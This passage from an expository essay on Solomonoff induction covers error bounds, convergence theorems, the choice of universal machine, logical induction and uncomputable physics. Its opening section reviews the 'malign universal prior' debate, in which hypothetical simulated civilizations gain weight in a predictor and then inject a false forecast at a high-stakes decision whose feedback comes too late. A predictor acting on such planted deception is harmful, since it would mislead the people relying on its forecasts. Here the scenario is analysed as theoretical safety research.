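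In the discussion that follows, Christiano replies that the inhabitants don't need to know the rule. They can write the same message in many places at once, as huge clumps of matter or in the highest-energy collisions anyone has produced, and they can ignore rules that print only noise. A competing program that reads our data directly has to find something like a magnetized spot on a hard drive hurtling through space. Christiano challenges Cohen to describe a rule that does this and is at least as simple as every rule that reads something an advanced civilization controls.

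Cohen is right that the inhabitants can't learn the rule, but Christiano's argument depends only on whether a randomly chosen short reading rule is more likely to pick out a deliberate signal than an ordinary camera. Christiano thinks the signal is far more likely, which is plausible for civilizations that fill their universe with signals, but neither of them has a calculation that settles it.

Cohen's second objection looks stronger. If restricting attention to important predictions helps so much, a program could do it directly, without simulating a civilization that thinks of it. That program would have no motive to deceive anyone, and if it were shorter than R, it would outweigh the inhabitants. One set of guesses from the debate gives 96 bits for the civilization's route, adding up the steps from the origin of life to the final deception, and 30 bits for the direct program. The ranges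 around these guesses, 47 to 277 bits and 18 to 100 bits, overlap. Christiano expects the direct program to be longer because it has to define the prior and what counts as an important prediction, whereas the inhabitants of a simple universe work those out for themselves.

Another worry is that the universal prior isn't computable, while the inhabitants' universe is. In *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument?*, the blogger nostalgebraist (2024) argues that the inhabitants therefore can't use the prior exactly or simulate anyone who does. This makes it harder for them to work out whom to target and what a false signal would achieve. It is less of an obstacle to copying a camera's data, which are computable if our universe is.

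In a review published with Xu's essay, Vanessa Kosoy attributes the rival hypotheses' enormous advantage to the predictor's Cartesian form. In Kosoy's view, the rivals need fewer bits to specify the link between a physical world and a stream of data. If hypotheses described only the physical world and needed no such link, the rivals would lose this advantage, though they wouldn't disappear.

### What a rival could do with the weight

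A rival program that outweighs the true copy does no harm at first, because it prints the true data and the forecasts stay as good as before. Its inhabitants can use its weight to distort the forecasts only once, because the first false bit it prints eliminates it.

John Wentworth, in another review of Xu's essay, finds this reassuring. As long as the data come from a computable source that the forecasts don't affect, the predictor does as well in the long run as the best program, so no group of inhabitants can keep misleading it. Christiano replies that the inhabitants don't have to keep misleading it, because they can wait for a decision on which feedback comes too late. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes such a case, in which people ask a predictor what someone in a sealed room will have concluded after a year of thinking. The true answer arrives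 a year later, when the people may already have acted on a false one.

Wyeth notes that the moments worth waiting for must be easy to describe. There aren't many short descriptions, so such moments become rarer as time goes on, and the predictor eventually learns that nobody is interfering. But this could take a very long time. Wyeth adds that the rival civilization would need simple physics, fairly rapid evolution, a lot of computing power, and a strong desire to influence universes it can never visit. It might also have to coordinate with other civilizations trying to do the same thing. Wyeth guesses that the universal prior probably isn't malign in practice, although the argument that it is malign has no obvious logical flaw.

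## How many mistakes come before the forecasts are right

In the Thue–Morse example, the predictor's log loss stopped growing at 4.65 bits because every rival of the true rule had failed. The full mixture always has rivals left, but its total log loss still has an upper limit. This limit depends only on the exact copy's starting weight, so it holds however many rivals there are and whatever they predict, even if some simulate civilizations that print true data until they see a chance to lie.

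### Dominance and regret

The mixture's probability for a string x is a weighted sum over all the hypotheses. No term in the sum is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any one term. If a hypothesis has weight w and gives x the probability p(x), then

M(x) ≥ w × p(x).

*Dominance* means that the probability the mixture assigns to the data is at least any hypothesis's weight times the probability that hypothesis assigns to them. For example, if a hypothesis has a weight of 1/1,000 and assigned the data a probability of 50%, the mixture must have assigned them at least 0.05%, even if every other hypothesis had ruled them out.

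Because log loss is minus the logarithm of a probability, dominance also limits the mixture's loss:

mixture's loss ≤ hypothesis's loss + log2(1/w).

For a hypothesis with weight w, the mixture's regret, its extra loss compared with that hypothesis, is at most log2(1/w) bits. This limit is about ten bits for a weight of 1/1,000 and K bits for a weight of 2^-K.

Sterkenburg proves this in one line, with no assumption about where the data come from. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) point out in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* that an adversary could choose the data. The limit doesn't grow with the length of the data, so the average regret per forecast shrinks towards zero as the data accumulate.

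K can be much larger than the regret because a long program may contain a lot of irrelevant material. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine a randomized forecasting program that comes with an endless supply of coin flips. Its complexity is infinite, so a limit of K bits is useless. But the coin flips contain no information about the data and can't help the program outpredict the mixture. Ebtekar and colleagues prove that the regret is at most the information that the competing program's code contains about the data, plus a constant that depends on the universal machine.

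### A universe with a thousand-bit program

Suppose the universe is deterministic and its exact copy is a program of K = 1,000 bits. The copy always gives the true bit a probability of 100%, so the copy's loss is zero and the mixture's regret equals the mixture's total loss. The mixture can therefore lose at most 1,000 bits over the whole history of the universe.

A forecaster who always names the more likely bit also makes at most 1,000 mistakes. Such a forecaster is wrong only when the predictor gives the true bit a probability of one half or less, and each time that happens, programs with at least half of the remaining weight fail. The total weight starts at no more than one and never falls below 2^-1000, because it always includes the copy's weight, so it can halve at most 1,000 times.

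The same reasoning works for other probabilities, since each one has a minimum cost in log loss. For K = 1,000:

| Probability given to the true bit | Loss each time, at least | Most times it can happen |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or less | 6.64 bits | 150 |
| 50% or less | 1 bit | 1,000 |
| 90% or less | 0.152 bits | 6,578 |
| 99% or less | 0.0145 bits | 68,967 |

Each row assumes that such forecasts use up the whole 1,000 bits, so the maximums can't all occur together.

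Another way to count mistakes is to add up the probability that the predictor gives to wrong bits. If p is the probability of the true bit, the shortfall 1 − p is never more than −ln p, where ln is the natural logarithm. At p = 0.5, for example, the two figures are 0.5 and 0.693. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, adds this inequality up over all the steps:

sum of (1 − p) ≤ sum of (−ln p) = −ln M(x) ≤ K ln 2.

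The factor ln 2, about 0.693, converts bits into natural-logarithm units. With K = 1,000, the limit is about 693, so a forecaster who drew each guess at random from the predictor's probabilities would expect at most that many wrong guesses.

The Thue–Morse example satisfies both rules. The predictor lost 4.65 bits, exactly the limit set by the true rule's starting weight. That limit allowed at most four wrong guesses, and the predictor made two. The shortfalls at the three uncertain steps were 0.64, 0.88 and 0.11, which add up to about 1.62, below the limit of 4.65 × ln 2, or 3.22.

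No other method could do much better across all universes of this complexity. Consider the 2^1000 universes that each begin with a different string of 1,000 bits and then emit only zeros. Nearly all have a complexity of about 1,000 bits. At each of the first 1,000 steps, half the universes that fit the data continue with a 0 and half with a 1, so any method guesses wrong about 500 times on average. Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2007) explain in *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* that a predictor of binary data can learn only one bit about its environment at each step.

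A predictor that used only the shortest program that fits the data could make far more mistakes. Each mistake might eliminate only that program, and about 2^1000 programs are shorter than the copy. Chernov and colleagues note that replacing the mixture with its single best hypothesis makes the error bounds exponentially worse. The mixture rules out wrong programs faster because each wrong guess removes at least half the remaining weight.

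### When the universe involves chance

If the data depend on chance, even a predictor that knows the exact laws will lose some bits. The best it can do is give each outcome its true probability. We then measure how quickly the Solomonoff predictor's forecasts approach the true probabilities. K is now the complexity of those probabilities.

Solomonoff's 1978 theorem limits the total squared difference:

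expected sum of (forecast − true probability)² ≤ (ln 2 / 2) × K.

"Expected" means averaged over all the data the source could produce, weighted by probability. For K = 1,000, the right-hand side is about 347 (apart from a constant that depends on the universal machine). Each forecast that is wrong by at least 0.1 adds at least 0.01 to the sum, so the expected number of such forecasts is at most about 35,000, however long the data continue.

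The proof begins with dominance. On every string, the mixture's regret against the true probabilities is at most K ln 2 in natural units, so its average regret is too. The total regret is a sum of regrets at the individual steps. If the true probability of a 1 is y and the forecast is z, the average regret at that step is

y ln(y/z) + (1 − y) ln((1 − y)/(1 − z)).

This quantity is the *relative entropy*, the average extra loss from forecasting z when the true probability is y. It is never less than 2(y − z)². For example, if the forecast for a fair coin is 80% heads, the relative entropy is 0.22 and twice the squared difference is 0.18. Twice the expected sum of squared differences is therefore at most K ln 2, and dividing by two gives Solomonoff's theorem.

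Solomonoff reports that Peter Gács extended the theorem to forecasts without rescaling. The limit for those forecasts is looser, and the rescaled ones can converge much faster.

Squaring can hide a lot of small errors. If the forecast at step n is off by 1/n, the squared errors add up to only about 1.64, but the errors themselves add up to infinity. The 1978 theorem therefore doesn't rule out infinitely many extra wrong guesses. Hutter, in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, closed this gap by comparing the Solomonoff predictor with an informed predictor that knows the true probabilities. Both guess at random in proportion to their forecasts. If the informed predictor expects to make E mistakes, the Solomonoff predictor's expected excess is less than

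H + √(2EH),

where H is at most K ln 2 plus a constant. Take K = 1,000 and ignore the constant. If the informed predictor makes a million mistakes, the Solomonoff predictor makes at most about 38,000 more, or 3.8%. If the informed predictor makes a trillion, the excess is at most about 0.004%. If the informed predictor makes only finitely many mistakes, so does the Solomonoff predictor.

### Convergence with probability one

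Since the expected sum of squared differences is finite, the forecasts converge to the true probabilities with probability one. The source could produce data on which they don't converge, but all such data together have probability zero. For example, a fair coin could come up heads forever, and the predictor would become almost certain of heads even though the true probability was 50% on every toss.

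Some of the exceptions are less obvious than an endless run of heads. Chernov and colleagues report that the forecasts can keep oscillating around the true probabilities even on some sequences that pass every computable test of randomness. A deterministic universe has no such exceptions, because it can produce only one sequence and the predictor converges on it.

Hutter also gives a limit on the total error that holds with high probability, not only on average. It uses a related measure of distance between probabilities, and the chance that the total exceeds K ln 2 by 20 or more is less than 1 in 20,000.

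### Forecasts of the distant future

A predictor can become very good at forecasting the next observation and still be bad at longer forecasts. Hutter illustrates this with a rule from Pierre-Simon Laplace. Suppose a forecaster assumes that a fixed proportion of ravens is black and initially considers every proportion equally likely. After seeing n ravens, all black, it assigns a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) to the next one being black. After 1,000 black ravens, that is 99.9%. But it assigns only about 0.1% to the next million all being black, and exactly zero to all ravens forever being black, no matter how many it has seen.

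The forecaster mistakenly spread the prior over a continuous range, which gives zero weight to a proportion of exactly 100%. The universal prior avoids this by giving "every raven is black" a positive weight.

For a deterministic universe, the exact copies' growing share of the weight guarantees good long-range forecasts. When chance is involved, a 1962 theorem by the statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins provides the guarantee. It requires *absolute continuity*, which means that any event the predictor gives zero probability has a true probability of zero. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that dominance ensures this. The mixture gives every event at least 2^-K times its true probability, so it can't give zero probability to anything that might happen.

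By the theorem, with probability one, the largest gap between the predictor's probability for any future event and the true probability shrinks to zero. This includes events that would take forever to check. Rathmanner and Hutter apply this to the ravens. If the source is computable and never produces a non-black raven, then with probability one the predictor's confidence that all future ravens will be black approaches 100%.

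*Algorithmic randomness and the weak merging of computable probability measures* (2025) contrasts this with *weak merging*, a notion from the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer that concerns only the next step. Laplace's forecaster achieves weak merging on an endless run of black ravens but never gets the long-range forecast right. Absolute continuity is close to the weakest possible assumption, because *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) shows that it is essentially necessary for agreement about all future events.

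The meaning of "with probability one" depends on whose probabilities are used. *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* (2023) interprets the theorem as saying that the first of two forecasters believes their forecasts will converge. That belief alone doesn't make them converge. In Solomonoff prediction, the first set of probabilities is the actual source's, so the guarantee is about what actually happens.

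Blackwell and Dubins's theorem also applies to two Solomonoff predictors with different universal machines, because each gives every event at least some fixed fraction of the probability that the other does. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) concludes that, with rescaled forecasts, all such predictors almost surely agree in the limit. "Almost surely" is necessary because, as Sterkenburg notes, for any two of them there are sequences on which their forecasts never converge. The theorem gives no rate, so agreement could take a very long time.

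### When the mistakes happen

Under any of these limits, the mistakes can come late. A predictor with a limit of 1,000 bits could lose 300 in the first hour and the other 700 a billion years later. A civilization that prints false data can't push the total above the limit, but it may be able to concentrate the loss on one important forecast. A predictor that loses 20 bits at a single step gave what actually happened a probability of about one in a million.

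Hutter could derive only a weak limit on the error of individual forecasts. In the simplest case, where the data so far are n ones in a row, the predictor gives a 0 a probability of roughly 2^-K(n), where K(n) is the complexity of the number n. For most n this is less than 1/n, but it rises sharply when n has a short description. Rathmanner and Hutter give the example that a 0 is more probable after exactly 1,000,000 ones than after 982,093, because a program that switches at 1,000,000 is shorter. The probability is still small, and the limit on the total error means that these spikes can't be too large or too frequent.

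### Small limits and short records

Nobody normally knows K, as Solomonoff acknowledges. Past losses give a lower limit. If an exact copy exists and the predictor has already lost 400 bits, K must be at least 400. But no record gives an upper limit, because the true program could always be a longer one that diverges from the shorter ones only later.

The limit is also useless if it is larger than the number of observations. If we use the earlier guesses of 16,000 bits for the laws of physics and 800 for the pointer, and leave out the initial conditions, the limit K would be 16,800 bits. A forecaster who always says 50% loses only 10,000 bits on 10,000 observations, so over a record that short, the exact copy doesn't guarantee a smaller loss than always saying 50%.

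The predictor can forecast well long before it has enough data to identify the exact copy, because a simpler hypothesis may limit its losses more tightly at first. Suppose a rough law takes 200 bits to state and always gives the true bit a probability of 99%, so it loses about 0.0145 bits at each step. The regret inequality applies to this law too, so after n steps the predictor has lost at most 200 + 0.0145n bits. That is a tighter limit than 16,800 until n reaches about 1.14 million. A camera that sends a million bits a second would reach that point in just over a second, while someone recording one bit a day would take about 3,000 years.

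### Mistakes still to come

Once some data have arrived, the number of mistakes still to come matters more than the total. Chernov and colleagues consider a sequence that repeats one picture forever. The picture is 512 by 512 pixels in 24-bit color and has no pattern that would shorten its description, so specifying it takes about 6.3 million bits. The limit on total mistakes therefore allows millions of them, but anyone who had seen the picture a few times would expect it again.

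The total limit is so high because it includes the bits needed to describe the first picture. Every program that matches the first observation needs those bits, whether it goes on to repeat the picture or show something else. They cancel when the predictor compares those programs, leaving only the few bits that specify what comes next.

Hutter's bound on future errors makes this exact. After l observations, the expected total of future errors is at most

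(K(source given the data so far) + K(l)) × ln 2, plus a constant.

The first term is the length of the shortest program that computes the source, given the past data as input. For the repeated picture, that program only has to copy the earlier data, so the term is very small. The total limit was in the millions, but after one picture the future limit is a small constant.

In another of Chernov and colleagues' examples, the data begin with a program for π and continue with the digits that it prints. If the program is 1,000 bits long and has no shorter version, the total limit is about 1,000 bits. After the predictor has seen the program, the data so far contain everything needed to compute the rest, so the remaining limit is only about K(l), the complexity of the number 1,000, which is perhaps ten to twenty bits.

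The proof again uses dominance, comparing the Solomonoff predictor with a second predictor. The second predictor makes the same forecasts for the first l steps, then gives each possible source a new weight based on how easy it is to describe given the data so far. Specifying this predictor takes little more than the number l, so the mixture contains it with a weight of about 2^-K(l). The regret inequality then gives the limit.

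A source that prints l zeros and then ones forever shows why the K(l) term is necessary. After exactly l zeros, a program that could read the data could find the switch point by counting them, so the first term is almost zero. But nothing in the zeros indicates a switch at that step, so the predictor gives the first 1 a probability of about 2^-K(l) and loses about K(l) bits. If l is a typical number near a million, the loss is about 20 bits.

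Chernov and colleagues also prove a version in which this term doesn't keep growing with the length of the data, as long as the data are typical of the source. This version uses a new kind of complexity, in which a program can't get information from where the data stop.

Future errors are few only if the past is informative about what comes next. Rathmanner and Hutter connect this with the philosopher David Hume's observation that induction seems to depend on the future resembling the past. The bound holds even if the future is different, but it is then higher. Solomonoff gives the example of a system that has answered many questions about algebra and is suddenly asked about linguistics. A source that produces answers in both subjects has a much longer description than one limited to algebra. The algebra answers would do little to shorten the part about linguistics, so the predictor could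 still make nearly as many mistakes there as if it had never seen any algebra.

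## Which parts of learning disappear and which remain

The limits on the Solomonoff predictor's errors cover mistakes that happen only because the data haven't yet ruled out enough wrong programs. Ordinary learners, such as scientists and weather forecasters, also face two problems that the Solomonoff predictor doesn't. No one may have thought of the right theory, or a forecaster may have the right theory but be unable to work out what it predicts.

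### Theories nobody has thought of

In 1859 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported that Mercury's orbit was turning slightly faster than Newton's theory allowed. Nobody had a satisfactory explanation until Einstein completed general relativity in 1915, and physicists then counted the old measurements as strong evidence for the new theory. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses this case to illustrate the problem of old evidence. A perfect Bayesian reasoner updates the probability of every hypothesis as each piece of evidence arrives, so evidence it already has can't favor a hypothesis it has just thought of.

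The Solomonoff predictor never adds a new hypothesis. Its mixture includes a program for general relativity from the beginning, and that program would have started gaining weight relative to Newton's theory with the first measurement precise enough to tell them apart.

No one has to search for the right program either. There are about 2 × 10^301 programs of up to 1,000 bits, and a computer that tested 10^18 of them every second would need about 5 × 10^265 times the present age of the universe to test them all. People find good theories only because they don't search blindly. They often start with a theory that nearly works and repair it. The Solomonoff predictor doesn't need to repair a program, because it is already running the repaired version. It eliminates a deterministic program at the first wrong bit, even if the previous billion were right.

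A learner with a short list of theories also has to worry that they are all wrong. Suppose a statistician considers only straight lines, and the data follow a curve. More data will identify the best line, but the forecasts will still be wrong, and updating by Bayes's rule will never introduce a curve. If the Solomonoff predictor's programs include an exact copy of the universe, realizability holds, so the predictor can't have this problem.

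Designing experiments also disappears, because the Solomonoff predictor only observes. A scientist with two theories left can set up a test for which they predict different results, but the predictor has to wait until the data happen to distinguish them.

### Working out what a theory predicts

Suppose two programs of equal weight fit all the data so far. They describe the same physics and the same history, and differ only in the rule that determines whether a lamp flashes at noon tomorrow. In program A, the lamp flashes if the 10^100th decimal digit of π is odd. In program B, it flashes if the 10^100th decimal digit of e, the base of natural logarithms, is odd. Both rules are short, but computing either digit by any known method would take far more steps than anyone could carry out.

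The Solomonoff predictor runs both programs. If both digits are odd, it forecasts a flash with certainty. If only the digit of π is odd, it assigns a 50% probability to a flash, and what happens at noon eliminates one of the programs.

A more limited reasoner might have the same two programs but be unable to run them as far as noon. About half of all digits are odd, so 50% is a sensible forecast. But when the lamp flashes, this reasoner doesn't know which program predicted it, so it can't learn from the flash by eliminating either one. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to weighing evidence on a pair of scales without knowing which side to put the weights on.

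A limited reasoner faces *logical uncertainty*, which means it is unsure what follows from its own beliefs because it hasn't computed the consequences. Demski and Garrabrant point out that an agent might know the true physics and the initial conditions, yet be able to infer only very roughly what they lead to. Such an agent would have the program for an exact copy of the universe and still not know what will happen tomorrow. The copy is valuable to the Solomonoff predictor because the predictor can also run it.

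### Tables, chairs and weather

People save computation by describing the world coarsely, in terms of tables and cold fronts instead of particles. Demski and Garrabrant note that descriptions at different levels don't match perfectly and may contradict each other, and that a reasoner with limited computing power has to decide when the coarser one is good enough. A commenter on MIRI's essay about embedded world-models adds that two descriptions can differ without either being finer, as when one groups people into families and the other groups them into organizations.

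An exact copy makes this juggling unnecessary for prediction. It follows every particle, and the pointer then picks out the observer's data.

Coarse models, like the 200-bit law in the previous section's example, still get weight in the mixture, but only because they are short. Needing less computation doesn't increase their weight. A person who wants to know whether it will rain still needs the concept of rain, because the predictor gives probabilities for strings of camera data, and someone has to specify which strings show rain.

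### Whether elimination counts as learning

The predictor still has to use the data to distinguish the true program from its rivals. A skeptic might say that this isn't learning, because the true program was among the predictor's hypotheses from the start.

Soares's remark about hard-coded environments comes from a discussion of how to score predictors. The scorer picks a set of possible environments, weights them, and takes the weighted average of the predictor's log loss. To make the score a test of learning, Soares includes every computable environment and gives simpler ones more weight. The Solomonoff predictor is the ideal predictor by this score.

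The earlier example with four programs shows the difference. Suppose one predictor has the Thue–Morse rule hard-coded, while another uses the mixture of all four programs. Their total losses depend on which universe they are in:

| True universe | Weight in the score | Loss of the hard-coded predictor | Loss of the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat 01 | 63.7% | Infinite | 0.65 bits |
| Repeat 011 | 31.8% | Infinite | 1.65 bits |
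| Thue–Morse rule | 4.0% | 0 | 4.65 bits |
| 01101, then zeros | 0.5% | Infinite | 7.65 bits |

The mixture's weighted average is 1.16 bits, and no predictor can do better with these weights. The hard-coded predictor beats the mixture by 4.65 bits in one universe and fails completely in the other three. The mixture does worse in that one universe because it has to learn from the data which universe it is in.

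The predictor has learned something from its data if different data would have led it to different predictions, which is the same test we would apply to a student. The mixture's response to every possible string of data was fixed before the first bit arrived, but this is true of any learning procedure on a deterministic computer, so it doesn't show that the predictor learns nothing.

The predictor learns only in a very narrow sense. It lowers the weights of hypotheses that predicted badly, but it never forms a hypothesis, improves one or combines two. Demski and Garrabrant describe Bayesian learning in general as ruling out models in this way.

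### A machine that adds 500 bits

An exact copy of the universe also doesn't remove the need to choose a universal machine before any data arrive. This choice determines which programs are short.

Suppose the true program is 1,000 bits long on one machine and 1,500 bits long on another. Its starting weight on the second machine is lower by a factor of 2^500, or about 3 × 10^150. The limits on the predictor's errors rise by half:

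| | First machine | Second machine |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the true program | 1,000 bits | 1,500 bits |
| Limit on total log loss | 1,000 bits | 1,500 bits |
| Most forecasts that give the true bit 50% or less | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Most forecasts that give the true bit 99% or less | 68,967 | 103,451 |
| Limit on expected wrong guesses, if each guess is drawn from the forecast | 693 | 1,040 |

A higher limit on mistakes doesn't always mean more mistakes. Suppose the second machine works like the first but prints nothing unless a program begins with a particular 500-bit password. Every working program then loses the same fraction of its weight, so the rescaled forecasts stay the same. Forecasts get worse only if the second machine makes wrong programs short compared with the true one.

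A contrived machine can do this to any degree. Suppose a designer who knows the first 71 bits of the data wants the predictor to get all of them wrong. The designer's machine begins by reading seven input bits. Unless all seven are 1s, it prints the wrong first bit. If they are all 1s, it reads seven more, and unless those are also all 1s, it prints the right first bit and the wrong second bit. This goes on for 71 rounds. If all 497 bits are 1s, the machine runs the rest of the input as an ordinary program, so it is still universal.

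Of the 128 possible groups of seven bits, 127 lead to the wrong first bit. The predictor therefore gives the wrong bit a probability of at least 127/128, or 99.2%. The same thing happens at each of the next 70 steps, adding at least seven bits of log loss per step. By the 72nd bit, only ordinary programs remain, and the forecasts are the same as on an ordinary machine.

So the extra length limits how many bad forecasts a designer can cause. With about 500 extra bits, a designer can cause 71 forecasts that give the wrong bit a probability close to 1, or 500 that are no better than a coin flip. Causing more requires making the true program even longer. Its length has no upper limit, so for any stretch of early data, some universal machine makes the forecasts terrible.

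The designer can make early forecasts arbitrary without knowing the data. On some machines, "a thousand 0s, then 1s forever" is a one-bit program, while "0s forever" takes 11 bits. After a thousand 0s, the odds between these two programs favor a 1 next by 1,024 to 1. This is a version of a riddle the philosopher Nelson Goodman posed about emeralds. Every emerald seen so far fits the rule "all emeralds are green", but also fits a rule under which emeralds first seen after some future date are blue. Most people find the first rule simpler, but the second is shorter on some universal machines.

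*Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*, an online post, raises the question of whether this free choice of machine makes complexity subjective. A commenter on the post argues that every language has some bias. English makes it easy to describe minds and intentions, Turing machines favor discrete systems like cellular automata, and some other language would favor continuous mathematics. Averaging over all the machines doesn't remove the choice, because the average needs weights, and choosing weights amounts to choosing another machine.

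The same commenter concludes that the perfect starting point for a learner would be "just the actual answer". A learner that started there would be like Soares's hard-coded predictor. If the universe's program is one bit long on some machine, a predictor that uses that machine can lose at most one bit in our universe and has almost nothing to learn. The choice of machine therefore determines how much the predictor must learn from the data and how much its designer has supplied.

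More data reduce the effect of a poor choice of machine. Another commenter points out that when several theories have parts in common, one program for all of them is shorter than separate programs for each. For example, if calculus takes a long program to describe on some machine, the predictor has to add that length only once, when the data first require calculus. Later theories can then reuse the description with almost no added length.

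### Restoring logical uncertainty

The Solomonoff predictor avoids logical uncertainty because it has unlimited computing power. Logical induction is an attempt to describe good reasoning for a reasoner with limited computing power, who has to guess the results of calculations before finishing them.

Ordinary probability theory is little help with this. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows logically from 1 + 1 = 2, as every mathematical truth does. By the laws of probability, a consequence is at least as probable as whatever implies it. A perfect Bayesian must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, without calculating anything.

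Demski and Garrabrant explain that starting with imperfect probabilities and updating them whenever someone proves a theorem works badly. No computable probability distribution agrees with all the consequences of a sufficiently rich theory, so a computable prior over computable distributions contains no correct hypothesis. As proofs come in, the probabilities can swing wildly without settling on reasonable estimates.

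Garrabrant and colleagues instead imagine a market with shares in every mathematical sentence. A share is worth $1 if its sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner sets the prices, which are its probabilities, and has to buy or sell at those prices. Meanwhile, a slow process of deduction proves theorems. If the reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, a trader can buy one share every day. Once the proof appears, the trader gains 50 cents a day, so its total profit grows without limit even though it risked only a fixed amount.

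The *logical induction criterion* rules this out for every trader who can work out the trades for day n in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) says roughly that no such trader with a limited tolerance for risk can earn unlimited profits.

They also found an algorithm that meets the criterion. It lists all the fast traders, gives each a limited budget, and combines them into one big trader, giving less weight to those further down the list. Each day it looks for prices at which the big trader can gain almost nothing, whatever the truth turns out to be. The possible gain on day n is at most 2^-n dollars, so the total never reaches a dollar. Suitable prices always exist because the traders have to adjust their orders smoothly as prices change. If a trader buys at one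 price and sells at another, there is a price in between at which it does neither.

Garrabrant and colleagues call this a Solomonoff-style approach. Traders take the place of programs, and a trader who keeps losing runs out of money, much as a wrong program loses its weight. The online post *Markets are Universal for Logical Induction* argues that the market design is general, since for any reasoner that meets the criterion, some market of traders can reproduce its prices.

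A reasoner of this kind can recognize patterns long before it can check them. Suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but nobody can prove this in general. Running the program would prove it for the nth output, but that might take centuries. The reasoner still learns to give "the nth output is 0, 1 or 2" a probability close to 100% by day n. It also learns to make its probabilities for the three outputs add up to about 100%, even when it can't tell which one is right. Garrabrant and colleagues compare it to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who could come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough of the earlier ones.

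If there is no fast way to predict distant digits of π, the reasoner learns to give each of them about a 10% chance of being a 7. In the lamp example, it would presumably treat both rules as about 50% likely to produce a flash, as the limited reasoner does. With unlimited thinking time, its probabilities become fully consistent. They also dominate the universal prior, so with enough time it can predict data about as well as the Solomonoff predictor.

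These guarantees are weak for any particular forecast. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a reasoner whose probabilities are all set to zero on day 23 still meets the criterion if it recovers. They concede that their algorithm is impractical, doesn't decide what is worth thinking about, and has poor known rates of convergence. The Solomonoff predictor's total loss in a deterministic universe is at most K bits, but logical induction comes with no comparable bound.

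Some of this weakness is unavoidable. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, prove that no program can compute consistent probabilities for all the sentences of arithmetic while giving every theorem a probability of 100%. A program can at most approach such probabilities through endless revision, with no way to tell at any stage how close it is. The prices in logical induction approach their limit this way. Mercier and colleagues find this kind of guarantee unsatisfying, because for finite beings "a miss here is as good as a mile". They suggest a weaker requirement. For example, a reasoner might not have to know every theorem, but if it has learned A and that A implies B, it should be able to conclude B.

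## When chance or uncomputable physics rules out an exact copy

An exact copy exists only if some deterministic program outputs the data bit for bit. There may be no such program for our universe. Its laws may involve real chance, it may split into branches, or its history may be uncomputable.

### A coin that stays at 50%

Suppose the laws are computable but a fair coin decides each new bit. Each deterministic program then has zero chance of matching every toss forever, and because all the programs can be listed one by one, the chance that any of them does so is also zero. The closest program to a copy reads random bits from its input and prints them, so it produces outcomes with the right probabilities but can't predict the next bit.

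The Solomonoff predictor's forecasts therefore approach 50% and stay there. Its log loss is about one bit per toss, the same as for someone who knew the laws perfectly. An exact copy eventually makes even very long forecasts reliable, but here the predictor gives the correct sequence of the next 100 tosses a probability of about 1 in 10^30. It can predict totals more reliably, and can be about 99.9% sure that the next 1,000 tosses will include between 450 and 550 heads.

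The predictor's total loss keeps growing on truly random coin flips, but it is bounded on a computable sequence that only looks random. For example, the binary digits of π pass the usual statistical tests, yet a program can print them.

Real data also contain noise, and a deterministic program that gets one noisy pixel wrong is ruled out. But a program can state the pattern as a rule and read the noise from its random input, so the predictor doesn't have to fit the noise and miss the pattern, as some critics conclude it must. A better rule leaves less noise to read. Suppose rule A takes 100 bits more to state than rule B, but B's errors are 5% larger. Each of B's errors then takes about 0.07 bits more to record, so A matches B's weight after about 1,420 observations and has 100 times B's weight fewer than 100 observations later.

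### A computable universe with unpredictable branches

In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, a measurement with two possible results produces a branch for each. The laws are deterministic, and a short program might generate the whole branching history, but an observer's data come from a single branch. If the splitting never ends, most branches have no finite pointer to pick them out, as with the sleeper who is copied every night, so no program prints the data that an observer in one of those branches receives.

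A program can instead read its choice of branch from the random input. If it chooses with the right probabilities, it makes the same forecasts as a program for a universe with real chance. Suppose a detector clicks in 90% of measurements. A program that treats the two branches as equally likely loses one bit per measurement, while one that uses the quantum probabilities loses 0.47 bits on average. After 1,000 measurements, the second program has lost about 530 fewer bits. The data can favor the quantum probabilities, but they can't show whether the other branches exist.

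Other interpretations have neither branches nor chance. In the physicist David Bohm's version, the exact starting positions of the particles determine every result, so the unpredictable information is in the initial conditions.

### Simple laws and endless initial conditions

In a hypothetical universe, the entire state is one number between 0 and 1, written in binary. At each step the number doubles, and the universe outputs the digit before the point and then drops it. If the number starts as 0.1011…, doubling gives 1.011…, so the universe outputs 1 and 0.011… remains. The next three outputs are 0, 1 and 1.

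This law is deterministic and fits on one line, but it only reads out the digits of the starting number. If that number is 1/3, which is 0.010101… in binary, a short program prints the digits. Almost every other number between 0 and 1 has no such program, long or short, because all programs can be put in a list and there are too many numbers to list. Chaotic systems in classical physics behave similarly, because forecasting further ahead takes more and more digits of the starting state.

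An uncomputable starting number may limit prediction no more than real chance does. If the number is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, its digits behave like coin tosses, and the predictor's forecasts approach 50%. How well the predictor does depends on whether some computable distribution describes where the initial conditions come from. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011) point out in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* that the usual convergence theorem gives no guarantee when the true probabilities are uncomputable.

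### What it means to call nature computable

The ordinary Church–Turing thesis holds that a Turing machine can carry out any calculation that a person could do by following fixed rules. The *physical* Church–Turing thesis, as stated in the online post *An additional problem with Solomonoff induction*, makes the much bolder claim that a Turing machine could simulate the universe in perfect detail, or at least any finite part of it.

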